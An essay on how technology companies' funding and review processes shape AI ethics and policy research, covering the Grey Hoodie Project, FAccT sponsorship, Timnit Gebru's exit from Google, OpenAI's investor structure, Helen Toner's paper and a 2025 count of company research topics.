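*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, when research linking smoking to lung cancer was hurting sales, tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to work closely with public health experts. They also set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986, the council boasted of having spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

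Much of this research was good, but the people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred basic cancer research and studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A reader could have checked every paper without noticing the bias, because it lay in the choice of topics.

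Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for financial ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015. Of these, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies, and 32 (97%) had some financial tie if student funding, internships and past jobs also counted. Another 16 had not published enough information about their funding, and if none of them had any ties, the figures would fall to 39% and 65%.

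This is weak evidence that companies were trying to win over their critics. Among all the AI professors whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company grants or awards. The companies seem to have been funding AI in general, including ethicists. The 97% figure also counts a student internship the same as a large grant.

Abdalla and Abdalla argued that money affects research whatever the funder intends, and noted that Google had made a similar argument when it dismissed criticism from a group funded by its rival Oracle. They did not claim that technology companies meant to influence academics. Lawsuits had revealed the tobacco industry's intentions, but none had opened the technology companies' files in the same way. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that their comparison of the two industries was imperfect and that they had chosen it partly to provoke a gut reaction. They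 wanted early readers who thought peer review was enough protection to ask whether it had been enough against the tobacco industry.

A lab's own researchers depend on the company more than these professors do, because it pays their whole salary. But their papers carry the company's name, so readers can take the connection into account, whereas hardly any reader will know that a professor once held a company fellowship.

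### Ethics instead of law

Ochigame made a more political argument in The Intercept, that companies promoted research on "ethical AI" to prevent strict laws. A government can leave a controversial technology alone, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban it. Companies tend to support the first two. Research on reducing bias helps them by suggesting that developers can fix a system that others want to ban. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require companies to test for bias.

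Ochigame also described a January 2019 meeting where Suleyman and Ito discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said they had begun with nobler intentions. DeepMind had launched its ethics unit only 15 months earlier. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so Ochigame's account is the only one.

The argument fits some of the labs' conduct well, including OpenAI's proposal for the AI Act, a typical mild option that would have spared developers who policed their own customers. The argument fits DeepMind's early ethics papers less well, since neither Gabriel's argument about values nor *Decolonial AI* served the company's interests.

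A topic that suits a company can also be worth studying. Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a founding paper on algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Ochigame thought Dwork's own intentions were honest.

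### Money at fairness conferences

FAccT, the conference that published both *Stochastic Parrots* and DeepMind's taxonomy, relied on the companies whose products its members studied. Google sponsored each of its first three meetings, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. Young and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the 2021 sponsors, along with several charitable foundations. They also counted at least nine steering committee members who listed a technology company as their affiliation.

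Their main example was a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the software's code and found that it met an American guideline on discrimination. Under the guideline, an employer's selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should.

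But Pymetrics had paid the university team and set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed all of this. The conference's reviewers may not have known, because they read submissions without the authors' names and FAccT did not then require authors to disclose their funding at submission. Pymetrics later advertised its software as "independently audited". Young and colleagues thought the team would probably not have submitted the paper if the software had failed, but nobody can check this, and they didn't show that the result was wrong. In 2022 FAccT began asking for more detailed disclosures.

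Some of the conference's members were also worried. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Industry influence was a major theme in the answers, and one person wrote that some questions are difficult to ask inside a company. The response rate of 6.5% is too low to show how common the worry was.

Large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), and most funding came from governments and nonprofits. But counts based on individual papers miss money that companies give to a whole department or university, and *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) acknowledges that its own figures have this problem. There has been little research on the effects of conference sponsorship,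 according to *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026).

### Timnit Gebru and Google's "sensitive topics"

The best evidence of a company interfering with papers comes from Google's own research division, which was separate from DeepMind, though both belonged to Alphabet. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw *Stochastic Parrots* from FAccT, and by early December she had lost her job. Gebru and Google agree that her departure followed this request (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about most other aspects of the episode.

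Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the email in which Gebru had described the dispute to colleagues, along with Google's reply. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. A senior manager then told her to retract it by 27 November. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them.

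Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks. He said it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her.

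Dean's complaint about the notice was reasonable if his dates were right. His complaint about the missing research is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references and discussed some work on both subjects. Authors can usually fix such a gap by adding a paragraph, and the conference was going to review the paper anyway. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. None of this proves that Google wanted to protect its language models, which were important to its search business. But scientists do not normally respond to an incomplete bibliography by ordering a retraction based on anonymous objections.

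The paper still came out. Bender, a tenured professor, did not depend on Google's approval, but she worried about the effect on people who did.

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) revealed a review procedure that had begun that June, according to three employees. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry and China. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light:

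- For a paper on systems that recommend content, a manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They removed every reference to Google's products. A passage in the draft said that such systems could spread disinformation, but the published version said they could promote accurate information.
- A paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
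- Another paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors cut a passage about possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law.

Google declined to comment on the story. Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI that year and that he was trying to improve the review process. The three papers came out, and the third still reported its main finding, but without the part that mattered most to lawyers and regulators, and readers could not have known this from the published version.

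No comparable set of drafts has leaked from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Their reviewers may have been more restrained, or their staff may simply have been less willing to leak. DeepMind's researchers complained to Hodson in 2019 about layers of approval, and the company had tightened its publication rules again by 2025.

### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors when its policy team began work. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, reduced his commitment in 2018, and OpenAI felt it could not keep up with companies that owned their own data centres, according to Fortune (2019). In March 2019 it announced the capped-profit company, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore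 make up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out.

OpenAI wrote rules to deal with conflicts between its investors' interests and its mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the two might conflict, such as those about payouts. Investors and employees also had to sign agreements putting the mission ahead of their returns.

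These voting rules applied to directors, but researchers could also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI wanted to offer employees something like the shares that start-ups use to attract staff, and policy was one of its three main areas of work. From then on, someone writing about how governments should regulate OpenAI could have a personal stake in its profits. Such a stake is a stronger interest than a salary because its value depends directly on how well the company does.

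When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product would have meant changing its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead, but within a year the company was selling access to its models.

The policy team's research did not become noticeably tamer after the investment. In April 2020 Brundage and his co-authors called for outside audits and regulation, and Clark and Hadfield proposed compulsory regulators the same year. But in documents issued in the company's name, the joint practices of June 2022 and the paper for Brussels, OpenAI asked for much less than its own researchers had.

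OpenAI gave up the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

### Helen Toner's paper

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure, and in 2023 one of its members tested how much criticism the company would accept. Helen Toner, who worked at the Georgetown research centre CSET, had joined the board in 2021. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, about how governments and companies can make their promises credible. They criticised the hype around ChatGPT, which they thought might have set off a "race to the bottom" on safety. They praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot Claude, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

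Altman reprimanded Toner in an email seen by the New York Times. According to Futurism's summary of the Times report, he wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He then tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. In November the board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and Toner resigned.

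The paper was probably not the main reason for the dismissal. Toner wrote afterwards that the board had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI down (Robison, 2023), and she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview (Fortune, 2024).

Altman's objection to the paper had some merit, because directors do not usually criticise their own company in public while a regulator is investigating it. But Toner's duty was to a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and whether AI companies keep their safety promises was closely tied to that mission. She could publish because Georgetown paid her and OpenAI had no power over the text. The paper did, however, put at risk her place on the board, where she had some influence over the company.

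### Departures from OpenAI

A year later Brundage voluntarily gave up the same kind of influence. By October 2024 he was advising OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness, meaning how prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI. He concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either.

Brundage gave two reasons for leaving OpenAI that bear on independence. The first was its control over publication: the company had become so prominent, and so many people inside it reviewed its publications, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. The second was bias. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was sure he had not entirely succeeded, and he thought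 people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake.

Brundage's resignation is more useful evidence than an angry one would be, because he still praised OpenAI and encouraged others to work there. He also expected to be more convincing from outside the industry, because listeners often dismissed insiders' warnings about rapid AI progress as hype. He accepted that he would lose access to some information, but thought enough was already public.

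OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team. The team's economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of the economic research team had since left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. The dispute concerned both the review of research and the choice of topics, and outsiders can't settle it without seeing the unpublished work.

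### The case for working inside

Company researchers can answer the critics with four arguments, and the record gives some support to each.

In-house teams have access to their companies' models, which Anthropic's team needed to run its 2022 tests on a series of models. Abdalla and Abdalla admitted that critical work on these systems is nearly impossible unless the companies allow it.

In-house policy teams can also change company decisions. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and producing its first several system cards. The experts DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold changed what it released. An academic who recommends such measures can't be sure that anyone at the company will read the recommendation.

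Many of their papers had outside co-authors. This protects a paper's independence only if the outsiders can object and publish without the company's permission, as Bender did. Pymetrics used the names of the outside co-authors on its paper to sell its product. Collaboration also benefits outsiders. Academics with industry funding publish more and say the funding lets them study more novel questions, according to research cited in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023).

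Company researchers also published findings that embarrassed their employers, as DeepMind's did in their work on toxic text and on Sparrow, and Anthropic's did in their test on the COMPAS data. These findings did go against the companies' interests, but most concerned research models that nobody was selling, and a company can gain credit for candour while risking little. A harder test of the researchers' independence is whether they asked for anything that would have lost their employer money or limited its freedom.

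### What the researchers asked for, 2019 to 2022

Several papers asked for limits on developers, including the one paying the authors. They differ most in who would enforce the limits:

| Work | Limit on developers | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, 2019 | Penalties for neglecting safety | Governments, courts and other companies |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Evidence for safety claims, with outside audits | Left to a future task force |
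| Clark and Hadfield, 2020 | Compulsory regulation, with fines | Private regulators licensed by governments |
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Regular tests of AI systems | Governments, with no more access than customers have |
| DeepMind's taxonomy, 2021 | Reducing many kinds of harm together | Mainly the developers |
| OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, 2022 | Stopping if a hazard is unacceptable | The company's own managers |
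| Anthropic's paper on predictability, 2022 | Audits, and outsiders on boards or oversight bodies | Governments and the companies |

Clark and Hadfield made the most demanding proposals, and Clark was working for OpenAI at the time. This counts against the idea that the labs let their staff propose only voluntary measures. But almost every proposal in these papers applied to the whole industry, so it would not burden the employer until a government acted, and none was for the employer to withdraw a product it was selling. Askell and colleagues had explained why a company might reasonably refuse to act before its competitors. Waiting for industry-wide rules is also the most comfortable position for a company, and the papers alone aren't enough to tell which reason mattered more.

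The choice of topics is more revealing. Researchers at the three labs wrote a lot about misuse, bias, races between developers and the measurement of AI, but much less about three subjects that clearly affected their employers' interests.

DeepMind's taxonomy included job losses and worse working conditions, and *Decolonial AI* discussed the low-paid workers who label data. In 2022 OpenAI published a research agenda on the economic effects of models that write code. These papers were lists of questions and concerns more than studies of what was happening to workers.

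The taxonomy mentioned that a model might draw readers away from a writer without breaking the law. OpenAI discussed copyright at length in a comment to the US Patent and Trademark Office's 2019 consultation, arguing that training AI on copyrighted works was fair use and so did not require permission. The comment was a legal argument for the company's position, and the policy researchers produced no comparable study of the other side.

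Askell and colleagues, and Brundage's team in 2020, treated antitrust law mainly as an obstacle to cooperation on safety. They did not ask whether governments should use it to keep AI companies from becoming too powerful. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that only rich companies could afford the largest models, but their remedy was to give academics public money for computing, which would leave the companies as powerful as before.

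Staff interests, as well as commercial pressure, could explain these gaps. Many of the staff had come from the Future of Humanity Institute and similar places, and they joined the labs because they were worried about catastrophic risks. They might well have chosen the same subjects at a university. But the labs chose to hire people with those interests, so they could shape the research without telling anyone what to study.

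### What company researchers study now

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader test by counting topics across many papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers divided credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each institution, used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks.

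They found that company safety research was concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and that companies had largely left bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the risky subjects they searched for, such as misinformation, medical uses and copyright. But the figure for university papers was only 6%, so company pressure can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the two groups subject by subject gives a better idea of what companies in particular were neglecting:

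| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies neglected misinformation and medical uses much more than universities did, while both neglected persuasion about equally. Only five papers covered copyright, too few for a meaningful comparison, although AI developers were facing nearly 30 lawsuits over it by 2025. Companies covered accuracy, which their customers care about, relatively well. The study did not count papers on labour or market power.

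The figures undercount what the labs had published. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which companies often report tests for persuasion and misuse. One of the four authors, Tim O'Reilly, also runs a publishing company, which has its own interest in copyright. That interest doesn't invalidate the counts, any more than OpenAI's name on a paper about audits invalidates the paper, but readers should know about it.

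Strauss and colleagues blamed the companies' neglect of certain subjects on both commercial incentives and the field's preoccupation with existential risk. They also thought outsiders lacked the necessary data. Companies can see how millions of people use their models, while academics mostly study public incidents and a few released sets of conversations. This would explain why universities neglected some of the same subjects.

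Their proposed remedy resembles the rules for reporting trades in financial markets. Developers would have to share records of how people use high-risk systems, with private details protected. Academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, because the records could otherwise be used against them in court. Outsiders could then study subjects that company researchers leave alone, without depending on a company's goodwill as the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company could still soften its own papers, but outsiders would have the data to show what it left out.
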